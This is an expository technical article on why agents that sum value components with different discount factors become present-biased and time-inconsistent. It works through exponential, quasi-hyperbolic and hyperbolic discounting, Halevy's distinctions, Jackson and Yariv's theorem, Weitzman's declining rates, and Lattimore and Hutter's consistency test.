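# Time inconsistency in agents that sum value components with different discount factors

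## Discount factors and what makes a plan time-consistent

Discounting means giving a reward less weight the later it arrives. Economists use it to describe how people save and borrow, and computer scientists build it into programs that learn from rewards. The usual model has one objective and one discount rate. An agent can also have several objectives, each with its own rate, and choose actions by the total value across them. Such an agent may later abandon its plan even though it has learned nothing new.

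Suppose an agent has two objectives, or *drives*, that value the same things but discount the future differently. One gives almost no weight to anything beyond the next few steps, while the other gives a reward fifty steps away nearly as much weight as a reward now. At every step, the agent adds up each option's value on the two drives and takes the option with the larger total. Now suppose it must choose between a small reward and a larger one that comes slightly later. While both are far off, the short-range drive adds almost nothing to either total, so the long-range drive determines the choice and the agent plans to wait. Once the small reward is immediately available, the short-range drive adds much more to its total than to the larger reward's, so the agent may take the small reward instead, even though its drives and the facts are the same as before.

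An agent with a single drive of the usual kind never does this. Seeing why takes a little formal apparatus.

### One drive, one discount factor

In the standard model, time runs in steps. At each step the agent is in some *state*, a description of its situation, and picks an *action*. It then receives a *reward*, a number that measures how good the step was, and moves to a next state, which may be random. If the reward and the probability of each next state depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there, the model is a *Markov decision process*. For example, the agent could be a delivery robot whose battery is either charged or flat. Driving while charged earns a reward of 1 and leaves the battery flat with probability 0.2. A flat robot can only recharge, which takes one step and earns 0. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. An obvious policy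 for this robot is to drive when charged and recharge when flat.

The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 10 now, 9 one step away, 8.1 two steps away, and about 3.5 ten steps away. This is called exponential discounting, or geometric discounting.

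The weights that an agent with discount factor γ places on all steps, 1 + γ + γ² and so on, add up to 1/(1 − γ). Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call this total the *effective horizon*, and it measures roughly how far ahead the agent looks. It is 2 steps for γ = 0.5, 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. An agent with γ = 0.99 therefore values an endless stream of equal rewards as much as 100 of those rewards without discounting. Rewards beyond the effective horizon still matter to the agent. With γ = 0.99, about 37 per cent of the total weight falls after the first 100 steps.

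The *value* V of a state is the discounted total that the agent can expect from that state onwards. The *Bellman equation*, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, relates the value of one state to the value of the next:

V = R + γV′

R is the reward of the current step and V′ is the expected value of the next state. If the rewards are 2, then 0, then 5, then nothing, and γ = 0.9, we can work backwards. The last step is worth 5, the one before it is worth 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the first is worth 2 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 6.05. Discounting each reward separately gives the same figure, 2 + 0.81 × 5. The robot needs one equation for each state. Its value when charged is 1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × the charged value + 0.2 × the flat value), and its value when flat is 0.9 × the charged value. Solving the two equations gives roughly 8.5 when charged and 7.6 when flat. Where there is a choice of actions, the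 agent takes the one with the largest R + γV′.

This agent keeps to its plans because the passing of time doesn't change how it ranks them. Suppose it can choose between a reward of 10 in five steps and a reward of 12 in seven. At γ = 0.9 they are worth 5.90 and 5.74, so it prefers the 10. A step later they are worth 6.56 and 6.38. Both values have grown by the same proportion, because one less step of delay removes one factor of 0.9 from each. The ratio between them therefore stays the same, and the agent still prefers the 10 when it arrives, since the 12 is then worth 9.72. The same holds for entire policies. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out in *Time Consistent Discounting* that multiplying all of an agent's discount weights by one positive number doesn't change its ranking of policies. In terms of the Bellman equation, today's agent values tomorrow at γV′ and tomorrow's agent will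 value it at V′, and any policy that maximizes V′ also maximizes γV′.

Time consistency depends on the exponential shape of the discounting, and looking a fixed distance ahead doesn't guarantee it. Lattimore and Hutter compare two agents in an environment where, at each step, the agent can either collect a reward and finish or move on to a slightly larger one. The rewards are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, and so on. The first agent counts rewards at this step and the next in full and ignores everything later. It compares 1/2 now with 2/3 next and moves on, intending to collect at the next step. There it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and moves on again, so it never collects anything. The second agent discounts exponentially, picks a stopping point at the outset and keeps to it. With γ = 0.9, the first three rewards are worth 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6075 from the start and the fourth only 0.583, so the agent plans to stop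 at the third and still prefers to stop when it gets there.

People often depart from the exponential pattern too. Lattimore and Hutter cite the common finding that many people prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but a month later would rather have 100 dollars today than 110 tomorrow. If they value money in proportion to its amount, no single daily discount factor fits both choices, because the first requires a γ above 100/110, or about 0.909, and the second requires a γ below it. A change in the ranking of two dated options due only to the passage of time is called a *preference reversal*. The usual explanation is *present bias*, which means greater impatience about delays that start now than about equal delays that start later.

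### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

In economics, the problem starts with Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). Strotz imagined a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over the years in the way that looks best today. If this person can reconsider the plan later, and every expectation about future desires and means comes true, "will he abide by it or disobey it"? Strotz answered that he will generally disobey it unless he discounts at a constant rate. In Strotz's example, a constant rate makes the importance of 1957 relative to 1958 the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so a person who decides in 1956 how to divide consumption between those two years would make the same choice in 1957. Someone with another pattern of discounting may overspend without noticing the conflict (now called the *naive* agent), bind their later conduct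 in advance (the *committed* agent), or choose a plan that allows for the later disobedience (the *sophisticated* agent).

Strotz's result applies only when the discount on a future pleasure depends on how far away it is, not on the calendar date. He gives the example of champagne on the 26th of September. A person may give it more weight as the day approaches, or may give it a fixed weight because that day is their birthday. The fixed weight causes no conflict between the person's earlier and later selves.

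Much of the later writing on this point conflated several ideas, which Halevy (2015) separated in *Time Consistency*. In his experiment, each participant chooses between 100 dollars and a payment one week later, and names the later amount that would just make up for the wait. They do this for three different waits.

| Amount named | When the person names it | When the 100 dollars would come | When the larger sum would come |
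|---|---|---|---|
| p | week 0 | week 0 | week 1 |
| q | week 0 | week 4 | week 5 |
| r | week 4 | week 4 | week 5 |

*Stationarity* concerns a single date of judgement. Preferences are stationary if delaying both options equally leaves their ranking unchanged, so p equals q. *Time invariance* compares different dates of judgement. Preferences are time-invariant if they are the same on each date when delays are counted from that date, so p equals r. *Time consistency* also compares different dates of judgement but holds the calendar dates of the payments fixed. The person's week 0 preferences about payments in weeks 4 and 5 stay the same when week 4 arrives, so q equals r. Present bias in week 0 makes p larger than q.

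Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. With the three amounts, this follows because two things equal to the same thing equal each other, and Halevy's general proof is hardly longer. Suppose preferences are stationary and time-invariant, and that today someone is indifferent between one payment in week 4 and a larger one in week 5. By time invariance, they will be indifferent in week 3 between the same payments in weeks 7 and 8, which are then four and five weeks away. By stationarity, they will still be indifferent in week 3 if both payments are moved three weeks earlier, to weeks 4 and 5. Their judgement in week 3 about weeks 4 and 5 therefore agrees with today's, which is time consistency. Similar arguments prove the other two implications. *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* (Millner and Heal, 2018) extends the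 result from single payments to whole streams of consumption.

None of the properties implies another on its own. A person might discount exponentially at γ = 0.9 on Monday and at 0.5 on Tuesday. Their preferences are stationary on each day but not time-invariant, so they will not keep to Monday's plans. The birthday champagne is the reverse case, as is a similar example from the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in which someone wants wine on day 10 in particular. Shifting every option by a day changes the ranking, so stationarity fails, yet the person and their later self agree about whether to have wine on day 10. Schwarz concludes that time consistency has some intuitive appeal but stationarity has none. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that counts every reward in full up to a fixed final date and nothing after it. This agent also never revises a plan, although its horizon shrinks with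 every step.

People can have some of these properties without the others. Halevy asked first-year economics students in Vancouver questions of this kind, with later payments between 99 and 110 dollars (and a parallel set at a tenth of the size), and then offered them the choice again when the sooner payment fell due. At least half of the students were time-consistent, but only about three-quarters of those made stationary choices. Of the students who were inconsistent, about half had stationary preferences, like the person who wakes up on Tuesday with a new discount factor. This counts against the practice in the literature of asking people on one day about near and distant payments and inferring time inconsistency from the difference. That comparison gives only p and q, and the inference also requires r. The sample was small, with 117 students in the main experiment and 59 in a second one,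 and the delays were short. Halevy suggests that preferences shift because people do not fully foresee when they will need cash, which may be especially true of students. The second experiment addressed the most obvious objection, that students in the first might have answered alike both times to hedge, since they knew a coin toss would decide whether the early or the late choice counted. The results were much the same when students did not know about the later choice while making the early one.

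For an agent with two drives, the *combined discount function* D(t) is the weight that the whole sum gives to a reward t steps away when all drives value the same reward. If the drives have different discount factors, D(t) does not shrink by the same proportion at every step, so the agent's preferences are not stationary and can't be both time-invariant and time-consistent. If the agent uses *reset weights*, applying the same weights to its drives at every step, it keeps time invariance and gives up time consistency. If it instead uses *carried-over weights*, multiplying each drive's weight by that drive's own discount factor as each step passes, it keeps to its plans, but its preferences depend on how long ago it started. Millner and Heal prove this for a group that adds up its members' utilities, and the same arithmetic applies to drives. They also observe that each member taken alone is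 both time-invariant and time-consistent, so the members' own preferences don't indicate which property the group should keep, which makes it harder to call time inconsistency a defect.

### Where such sums occur

The most familiar case is a person with competing motives, who wants to rest this evening and also wants to be healthy at seventy. Ekeland and Lazrak (2008), in *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent*, cite psychological experiments in which people take immediate gratification even when the delayed cost is high, which suggests a discount rate that falls as outcomes get further away. The sum of a patient and an impatient motive would produce that pattern, but so would other things, so the pattern alone is weak evidence that a person has two motives with different discount rates. Another possible cause is risk, since Halevy notes that a payment today is certain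 while every later one might never arrive.

Groups are a clearer case because their components are separate people, so nobody has to infer them. Millner and Heal list families deciding how much to save, partners dividing a firm's profits between payouts and investment, communities that own a natural resource, and countries with a sovereign wealth fund. In each case, people with different attitudes to delay share an asset and must agree on a single plan. Governments can also be time-inconsistent for another reason. Ekeland and Lazrak model a government that adds up the lifetime utilities of living and unborn generations and discounts the future at a different rate from its citizens. Under a simple rule for sharing consumption among the living, the resulting discount function is a mixture of two exponentials, like that of the two-drive agent. If the government's rate equals the citizens' rate,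 the mixture becomes a single exponential and the inconsistency disappears.

In reinforcement learning, where programs learn policies from reward, a designer can have the program keep several value estimates, each with its own γ, and choose actions by the weighted sum of those estimates.

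## Computing how the sum discounts and where its preferences reverse

The agent's weights and discount factors are enough to compute how steeply it discounts and when its ranking of two rewards will change. The calculation is simplest when all the drives value the same reward, because their sum then acts like one drive with a non-exponential discount function. If one drive values food and another values money, no single discount function describes the agent, but a short formula still gives the delay at which its ranking changes.

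### Drives that value the same reward

Suppose drive i has weight wᵢ and discount factor γᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. A reward of 1 that arrives in t steps is worth γᵢᵗ on drive i, so to the agent as a whole it is worth

D(t) = w₁γ₁ᵗ + w₂γ₂ᵗ + … + wₙγₙᵗ

With a single drive, each extra step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same γ. With several drives, the multiplier is D(t + 1)/D(t), the *one-step factor*, which depends on t. The *share* of drive i at distance t is wᵢγᵢᵗ/D(t), the part of the agent's valuation that comes from that drive. The one-step factor is the average of the discount factors, weighted by the drives' shares. At t = 0 the shares are just the weights wᵢ. Further out, the short-range drives have lost most of their share because they shrink fastest, so the average moves towards the largest γ.

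For two drives with equal weights and discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, the figures are as follows.

| Distance t | D(t) | Share of the 0.9 drive | One-step factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 50% | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 64% | 0.757 |
| 2 | 0.530 | 76% | 0.806 |
| 3 | 0.427 | 85% | 0.841 |
| 5 | 0.311 | 95% | 0.880 |
| 10 | 0.175 | 99.7% | 0.899 |

Replacing the two drives with a single one at the average factor of 0.7 gives the right value for a reward one step away but undervalues later rewards by a growing factor. A reward ten steps away would be worth 0.7¹⁰, or 0.028, when the agent values it at 0.175, about six times as much. This happens because the average of different numbers' tenth powers is larger than the tenth power of their average, and the same holds for any delay longer than one step. Averaging the discount *rates* undervalues rewards even more. The rate r that corresponds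 to a discount factor γ satisfies γ = e⁻ʳ, and the average of the two rates here corresponds to a factor of only 0.67. *Equilibrium Singular Dividend Control with Regime Switching and Bankruptcy under Non-Exponential Discounting* (2026) models a company whose managers weigh a patient and an impatient group of shareholders. With the parameters chosen there, using the average rate would set the company's dividend barriers, the levels of reserves above which it pays out, too low.

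### Why the sum is always present-biased

Jackson and Yariv's *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011) contains the best-known example of a reversal in such a sum. In a household of two, Constantine has a daily discount factor of 0.5 and Patience has one of 0.8. They enjoy everything equally and choose whatever has the larger total value for the two of them. Offered 10 units of enjoyment each today or 15 each tomorrow, they take the 10, because 10 + 10 = 20 is more than 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5. If both offers move a day later, the 10 units each are worth 13 in total and the 15 units each are worth 13.35, so the household prefers to wait for the 15. It still prefers to wait however much further both offers are delayed.

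Constantine always prefers the 10 and Patience always prefers the 15, however far off the rewards are. But Constantine's loss from waiting shrinks faster with distance than Patience's gain. When the 10 units are available today, Constantine loses 2.5 by waiting and Patience gains 2. When they are a day away, Constantine's loss has halved to 1.25, while Patience's gain has fallen only to 1.6. The household waits whenever its one-step discount factor is above 10/15, or 0.667. The factor is 0.65 between today and tomorrow, so the household takes the 10, and 0.685 between tomorrow and the day after, so it prefers to wait.

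Jackson and Yariv prove that every such sum is present-biased if all the drives value a given reward equally and at least two drives with positive weight have different discount factors. They call an agent present-biased if postponing two rewards by the same amount never makes it less willing to wait for the later one and, for any gap between the rewards, makes it switch from the earlier reward to the later for some reward sizes.

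Both properties follow if the one-step factor rises with distance, and it does. Let m be the one-step factor at distance t. One step further out, each drive's share has changed in proportion to its γᵢ. The new one-step factor is therefore the average of the γᵢ², taken with the old shares, divided by m. Subtracting m gives the increase:

(average of γᵢ² − m²) / m

The numerator is the variance of the discount factors, which is positive as long as drives with different factors have a share. In the table, the average at t = 0 is 0.7 and each factor differs from it by 0.2, so the variance is 0.04. Dividing by 0.7 gives 0.057, which is the increase from 0.700 to 0.757.

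If the rewards are k steps apart, the agent compares the ratio of their sizes with D(t + k)/D(t). This is a product of k one-step factors, so it rises with distance too. When the rewards are one step apart, the agent in the table always prefers the larger one if the smaller is worth less than 70 per cent of it, and always prefers the smaller one if it is worth 90 per cent or more. For ratios in between, the agent's preference reverses at some distance. If the choice is between 8 and 10 one step later, the agent takes the 8 when it is immediate or one step away, and plans to wait for the 10 when the 8 is two or more steps away.

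Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, correctly stress that any difference in discounting is enough to produce present bias, but a small difference has a small effect. With equal weights and discount factors of 0.89 and 0.91, rewards one step apart produce a reversal only if the ratio of the smaller to the larger lies between 0.90 and 0.91, and an observer might never see such a pair. The theorem also needs positive weights. If an agent gives the 0.9 drive a weight of 2 and subtracts the 0.5 drive, its one-step discount factor starts at 1.30 and falls towards 0.9, which is the opposite of present bias.

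Adding present-biased drives doesn't remove the sum's present bias. Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko (2016) show in *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* that if different discount functions can be ordered from least to most present-biased, any weighted average of them is strictly more present-biased than the least present-biased one. Exponential drives are the special case in which no component has present bias.

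A rising one-step factor makes the agent abandon its plans only if it uses reset weights. With carried-over weights, the agent in the table would still follow its original plan. After one step, it would give its 0.9 drive a weight of 64 per cent and discount the next step at 0.757. After two steps, the weight would be 76 per cent and the discount factor 0.806.

### Hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting as sums

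Economists and psychologists usually describe present bias with a discount function chosen to fit people's behaviour, without assuming that several drives cause the bias. Yet the two most common functions are sums of exponentials.

*Quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, which economists associate with David Laibson, gives an immediate reward a weight of 1 and rewards at later steps weights of βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, where β and δ are both between 0 and 1. *No Effects of Psychosocial Stress on Intertemporal Choice* describes the inverse of β as the extra weight on immediate rewards. An agent has exactly this discount function if it sums a drive with factor δ and weight β and one with factor 0 and weight 1 − β. The drive with factor 0 values only what is available now. If β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, the one-step factor is 0.665 for the first step and 0.95 for every step after that, because the factor-0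 drive gives later rewards no weight. This agent's ranking can reverse only when the earlier reward becomes immediate. Jackson and Yariv consider a similar drive that values having something now but is indifferent to the amount. In that case the sum behaves like an ordinary exponential discounter with a fixed penalty for having nothing today.

*Hyperbolic discounting* uses the function 1/(1 + kt), where k is a positive number that measures impatience. It takes infinitely many drives. Jackson and Yariv spread the discount factors evenly between 0 and 1, so that the sum becomes an integral:

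D(t) = ∫₀¹ γᵗ dγ = 1/(1 + t)

The one-step factor is then 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and approaches 1 because some drives have discount factors arbitrarily close to 1. For other values of k, the discount rates need to follow an exponential distribution with mean k, in which higher rates are steadily rarer. Tan, Wei and Zhou (2019) give the more general version in *Failure of Smooth Pasting Principle and Nonexistence of Equilibrium Stopping Rules*, where a gamma distribution of rates produces the discount function 1/(1 + kt) raised to any positive power.

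A few drives can approximate the hyperbola at short delays. *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* uses ten exponential components, which for k = 1 have discount factors of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. Their average gives a reward ten steps away a weight of 0.087, compared with 0.091 for the hyperbola. At a hundred steps, the average is about a seventeenth of the hyperbola's weight, because only the 0.95 component still contributes noticeably and it shrinks by 5 per cent a step.

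The same function can arise in an agent with only one drive. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* recounts an argument by Sozou about rewards that may be lost before they arrive, such as an animal's stored food, which a rival may steal. If the risk per unit of time is constant and known, the expected value of the food falls exponentially with delay. If the animal doesn't know the risk, it should average over the possible risks, and for a suitable distribution of risks the resulting discount function is exactly hyperbolic.

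An animal in this position that learns from experience has no reason to overturn its plans. Suppose the chance of a raid at each step is either 50 per cent or 10 per cent, and both are equally likely at first. After one step without a raid, the probability of the lower risk is 0.9/(0.5 + 0.9), or 64 per cent. After two, it is 76 per cent. These are the shares in the table above, so updating on survival has the same effect as using carried-over weights. On the first day, this animal discounts exactly as the two-drive agent does, and they differ only in what they do later.

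### Which other discount functions are sums

Ebert, Wei and Zhou, in *Weighted discounting*, call any weighted average of exponentials a *weighted discount function*, including averages over infinitely many rates. A theorem Sergei Bernstein proved in 1928 lets us recognize one without finding the weights. As Tan and colleagues state it, a continuous discount function D with D(0) = 1 is a weighted average of exponentials if and only if its derivatives alternate in sign, with the first never positive, the second never negative, and so on for all higher derivatives.

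Felix Hausdorff proved a counterpart for time that runs in steps, using differences in place of derivatives. The sequence from the table, 1, 0.7, 0.53, 0.427, falls by 0.3, then 0.17, then 0.103. Those falls shrink by 0.13 and then 0.067, and the difference between these two numbers is 0.063. Hausdorff's theorem says that a sequence is a weighted average of exponentials with factors between 0 and 1 exactly when none of its terms or repeated differences, computed this way, is ever negative. It is easy to see that such an average meets this condition, because n rounds of differences turn each term wᵢγᵢᵗ into wᵢγᵢᵗ(1 − γᵢ)ⁿ, which can't be negative. It is harder to prove that every sequence meeting the condition has suitable weights.

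Some simple discount functions fail the test. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that counts this step and the next in full and ignores the rest, so its discount sequence is 1, 1, 0. The drop between steps grows from 0 to 1, which no set of positively weighted drives could produce. Tan and colleagues count the function e^(−atᵏ), where a is a positive constant, as a weighted average of exponentials for every positive k, but this is correct only for k up to 1. When k = 2, for example, the curve starts out flat and then steepens, which a positively weighted sum of exponentials never does.

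Not every present-biased discount function is a sum, either. The sequence 1, 0.6, 0.37, 0.36 has one-step factors of 0.60, 0.62 and 0.97, so it becomes more patient at every step. But it falls by 0.4, 0.23 and 0.01, and those falls shrink by 0.17 and then 0.22. The next difference is 0.17 − 0.22 = −0.05, and a sum can't produce a negative value there. The small first increase in the one-step factor would require the drives' discount factors to be nearly equal, but the large second increase would require them to be far apart.

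### The lowest rate governs the far future

The drive with the largest discount factor eventually dominates the sum, however small its weight. If γ₁ is the largest factor, the contribution of any other drive j relative to drive 1 is (wⱼ/w₁)(γⱼ/γ₁)ᵗ, which shrinks towards zero as t grows. The one-step factor therefore approaches γ₁. The weights affect only how long this takes, and it can happen quickly. If the 0.9 drive has a weight of 1 per cent and the 0.5 drive has 99 per cent, the 0.9 drive contributes more than half of D(t) from the eighth step onwards.

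The economist Martin Weitzman made this result famous with *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998), which considers someone who must decide today about a project with effects centuries away, such as limiting climate change, without knowing what interest rate will then apply. He argues that the decision-maker should average the discount factors that the possible rates imply, not the rates themselves. High rates make the distant future worth almost nothing, so they contribute almost nothing to the average, and the combined rate falls towards the lowest possible rate. When the possible rates are constants, Weitzman shows that the combined rate falls at a speed equal to their weighted variance, which is the continuous-time form of the increase in the one-step factor above.

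Anchugina and colleagues illustrate this with three equally likely rates of 1, 2 and 3 per cent a year. The combined rate starts at 2 per cent and falls to about 1.4 per cent after a hundred years and 1.15 per cent after two hundred. The idea has had some influence on policy. Freeman, Groom and Pizer note that the United Kingdom and France have adopted schedules of declining discount rates for public projects, and ask whether the United States should do the same.

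The result describes how the agent compares one distant date with another. Weitzman notes that the distant future as a whole may still count for little. For example, the agent in the table discounts step 51 relative to step 50 by a factor of almost exactly 0.9, but it values a reward at step 50 at only 0.0026 times an immediate one.

It also depends on the components being exponential. Anchugina and colleagues analyze the case where each component is hyperbolic, as in a household whose members are all present-biased. No component then becomes negligible, because the ratio between two hyperbolas with different values of k approaches a constant. In the long run the average behaves like a hyperbola whose k is the *harmonic mean* of the components' values, the inverse of the average of their inverses. For three equally weighted components with k of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, that is about 0.016, well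 above the lowest.

### Drives that value different things

Now suppose that the 0.5 drive values only food and the 0.9 drive values only money. The agent's choices between food rewards follow an ordinary exponential discount function with γ = 0.5, and its choices between sums of money follow one with γ = 0.9. It never reverses either kind of choice, so someone who tested it with money alone would conclude that it was time-consistent. Reversals occur only when it has to trade food against money. With equal weights, a unit of food at distance t is worth 0.5ᵗ and a unit of money is worth 0.9ᵗ, so the ratio between their values changes at every step, whereas a single discount function would keep it constant.

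Let the short-range drive have weight w_S and factor γ_S, and the long-range drive have weight w_L and a larger factor γ_L. The agent can have a short-drive reward of size a at distance d, or a long-drive reward of size b that comes k steps later. The short-drive reward is worth w_S · a · γ_Sᵈ and the long-drive reward is worth w_L · b · γ_L^(d+k). Setting the two equal and solving for d gives the *reversal distance*:

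d* = ln[ w_S · a / (w_L · b · γ_Lᵏ) ] / ln(γ_L / γ_S)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The agent prefers the short-drive reward below d* and prefers the long-drive reward above it. For equal weights, discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, two rewards of 10 and a gap of ten steps, the numerator is ln(1/0.9¹⁰) = 1.054 and the denominator is ln 1.8 = 0.588, so d* is about 1.8. Direct calculation gives the same result. The table leaves out the equal weights because they don't affect the comparison.

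| Steps until the short-drive reward | Its value | Value of the long-drive reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 3.49 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 3.14 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 2.82 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 2.54 |

The agent plans to wait for the long-drive reward while the short-drive reward is two or more steps away, but switches to the short-drive reward when it is one step away.

If d* is negative, the agent never reverses, because it prefers the long-drive reward even at the last moment. In this example, that requires a long-drive reward larger than about 28.7. Making the short-drive reward 1.8 times as large moves the reversal only one step further out, so even big changes in the rewards shift it modestly. Bringing the two discount factors closer together also moves it outwards. With factors of 0.8 and 0.9, the agent still prefers the short-drive reward eight steps ahead and prefers the long-drive reward from nine steps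 onwards.

When both drives value both rewards, the agent reverses its preference only if the ratio of the rewards' sizes is within a certain range, and it never gives up a larger, earlier reward for a smaller, later one. When each drive values a different reward, any preference for the short-drive reward at close range reverses at some greater distance. If the long-drive reward in the example is cut from 10 to 0.01, the agent still plans from fourteen steps away to give up the short-drive reward of 10 for it, even though both options are worth less than a thousandth of a unit to the agent at that distance.

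The other difference is that the reversal can favour the later reward. Suppose the long-drive reward is 10 and comes first, and a short-drive reward of 40 follows one step later. When the first reward is two steps away, it is worth 8.1 and the second is worth 5, so the agent plans to take the first. When the first reward arrives, it is worth 10 and the second is worth 20, so the agent waits. This looks like unexpected patience, but as before, the preference reverses because the short-range drive counts for more as both rewards come closer. The formula covers this case if k is negative. Present bias is therefore a reliable sign of unequal discount factors only where the drives value the same reward.

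Many agents will fall between the two cases, with drives that partly agree on what is valuable. Each kind of reward then has its own combined discount function, in which drive i's weight is wᵢ times the value drive i assigns to that kind of reward.

### How a long horizon acts as a hidden weight

Equal weights give the drives equal influence over an immediate reward, which isn't discounted, but not over a steady stream of rewards. A drive values a steady reward of 1 per step at its effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 for the 0.5 drive and 10 for the 0.9 drive. When the agent chooses once and for all between steady streams, the long-range drive therefore counts five times as much as the short-range one. The agent would take a stream of 1 per step for the long-range drive, worth 10, over a stream of 3 per step for the short-range drive, worth 6. If the long-range drive's discount factor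 were 0.99 instead of 0.9, it would count fifty times as much.

One correction is to multiply each drive's value by 1 − γ, so that a steady reward of 1 is worth 1 on every drive. Jackson and Yariv omit this step and point out that doing so gives patient members of a group more weight. The correction doesn't affect their theorem, which holds for any positive weights, but it changes the discount function. With evenly spread discount factors, the corrected sum is 2/((t + 1)(t + 2)) instead of 1/(1 + t), so at long delays the weight on a reward falls roughly as 1/t².

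For the drives with factors 0.5 and 0.9, the correction changes equal weights to 5/6 and 1/6. If both drives value the same reward, the first one-step factor drops from 0.70 to 0.57, though the long-run limit is still 0.9. In the example with food and money, the agent now holds out for the long-drive reward only from five or more steps away, rather than two or more. The correction also favors the short-range drive, which now counts five times as much as the long-range one when the choice is between single immediate rewards. No fixed pair of weights treats the two drives equally for both single rewards and steady streams, so whoever sets the weights has to decide which comparison matters more.

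## Testing whether a way of summing is time-consistent

The combined discount function describes how an agent weighs the future at one moment. How it weighs the same dates later determines whether it keeps to its plans, so a test for time consistency has to compare its weights at different ages. An exact test exists for a single stream of rewards, and it extends easily to sums of drives. It also helps explain several theorems that seem to rule out any time-consistent way of summing.

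### The test for one stream of rewards

Lattimore and Hutter let an agent's discounting change as it ages. At age k, the agent has a list of weights, one for each date from k onwards, and multiplies the reward it expects on each date by that date's weight. They call the list a *discount vector*. Write d_k(t) for the weight that the agent gives at age k to date t. The agent is time-consistent if, in every possible environment, its lists at different ages pick the same policy for the dates that remain. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this holds exactly when each later list is a rescaled copy of the first:

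d_k(t) = α_k · d_0(t) for every date t from k onwards

The number α_k may depend on the agent's age but not on the date. An agent with a fixed final date passes the test, because its weights for the remaining dates never change. An agent that counts only the current step and the next one fails it. At age 0 this agent gives dates 1 and 2 the weights 1 and 0, and at age 1 it gives them the weights 1 and 1. Multiplying the first pair of weights by a single number cannot produce the second pair.

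Rescaling the weights is enough for time consistency because it leaves every ranking unchanged. It is also necessary. Suppose the agent is indifferent at age 0 between two rewards on different dates. If the ratio between its weights for those dates has changed by age k, it then strictly prefers one of the rewards. If the other reward is made slightly larger, by too little to change that preference, the agent prefers the enlarged reward at age 0 but not at age k, which is a preference reversal. A time-consistent agent must therefore keep the same ratio for every pair of dates, which means that its later weights are a rescaled copy of its original ones.

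Strotz's result is a special case. He assumed that a reward's weight depends only on how far in the future it is, so d_k(t) = D(t − k). Between ages 0 and 1, the test then requires D(t − 1) = α₁D(t) for every t from 1 onwards. Each extra step of delay therefore divides the weight by α₁, which is exponential discounting with γ = 1/α₁.

Far more agents are time-consistent when the list doesn't have to slide. An agent can start with any list of weights, however irregular, and stay time-consistent by keeping the same weights for the dates that remain. Lattimore and Hutter note that every time-consistent agent does this, except that it may rescale its later lists. The shape of a discount function at one age therefore can't show whether the agent is time-consistent.

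An agent that fails the test would change its plans in some environment, though it may never encounter that environment. Many game-playing programs fail because they look a fixed number of moves ahead. Lattimore and Hutter say that serious problems seem rare among these programs, presumably because few games keep offering a slightly better reward for waiting a little longer.

### Agents that nearly pass

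The test requires an agent's lists to be exact rescaled copies of each other, so a computer that rounds its discount weights will usually fail it. Lattimore and Hutter therefore also ask how much an agent can lose if its lists are almost rescaled copies.

They measure the distance between two lists by adding up the absolute differences between their weights on the dates that both cover. The loss, or *regret*, is the value of the original plan minus the value of what the agent gets by re-planning at every step, both judged by the age-0 list. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the regret is at most

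dist(d₀, d₁) + dist(d₁, d₂) + … + dist(d_{t−1}, d_t) + dist(d₀, d_t) + ε

Here t is the age by which the original plan has at most ε of expected value left to collect. Roughly, the bound holds because each new plan is at least as good as the old one when judged by the new list, so it can be worse by the old list only to the extent that the two lists differ.

Cutting off a long horizon does little harm. Suppose an agent discounts at 0.9 but looks only 50 steps ahead. If it gives date t the weight 0.9ᵗ at every age, its consecutive lists of weights differ only in the one new date that comes into view. The distances between consecutive lists add up to at most 10 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.05, while the agent could collect up to about 10 in total.

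Rescaling the later lists changes the bound but not the agent's behaviour. For example, an exponential agent that restarts its list at 1 on every step never changes a plan, yet its successive lists are a distance of 1 apart. The lists should therefore be rescaled to bring them close together before the bound is applied. For an agent with reset weights and two equally weighted drives that value the same reward, the tightness of the rescaled bound depends heavily on the discount factors. With factors of 0.89 and 0.91, scaling each list to 0.9 times the previous one limits the regret to about 0.10 out of a possible 10.1. With factors of 0.5 and 0.9, a scaling of 0.8 gives a limit of 2.3 out of a possible 6, so the bound guarantees little.

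An agent can lose almost as much as the bound allows. Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that always ignores the current step and gives every later date the same small weight, up to a deadline. It can start a steady stream of rewards at any time, and the stream improves slightly with each step it waits. At every step, the agent plans to start the stream on the next step, then postpones it again. It ends up with a single reward just before the deadline instead of a stream.

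### Applying the test to a sum of drives

If drive i has weight wᵢ(k) at age k, the whole agent gives date t the weight

d_k(t) = w₁(k)γ₁ᵗ⁻ᵏ + … + wₙ(k)γₙᵗ⁻ᵏ

If the weights reset, wᵢ(k) is always wᵢ, so the weight on a reward depends only on its delay from the present. This method passes the test only if the sum is exponential, so it fails whenever drives that value the same reward have different discount factors. If the weights carry over, wᵢ(k) is wᵢγᵢᵏ. Multiplying this by the discount γᵢᵗ⁻ᵏ gives wᵢγᵢᵗ, which doesn't depend on k, so the agent gives each remaining date the same weight it gave at the start.

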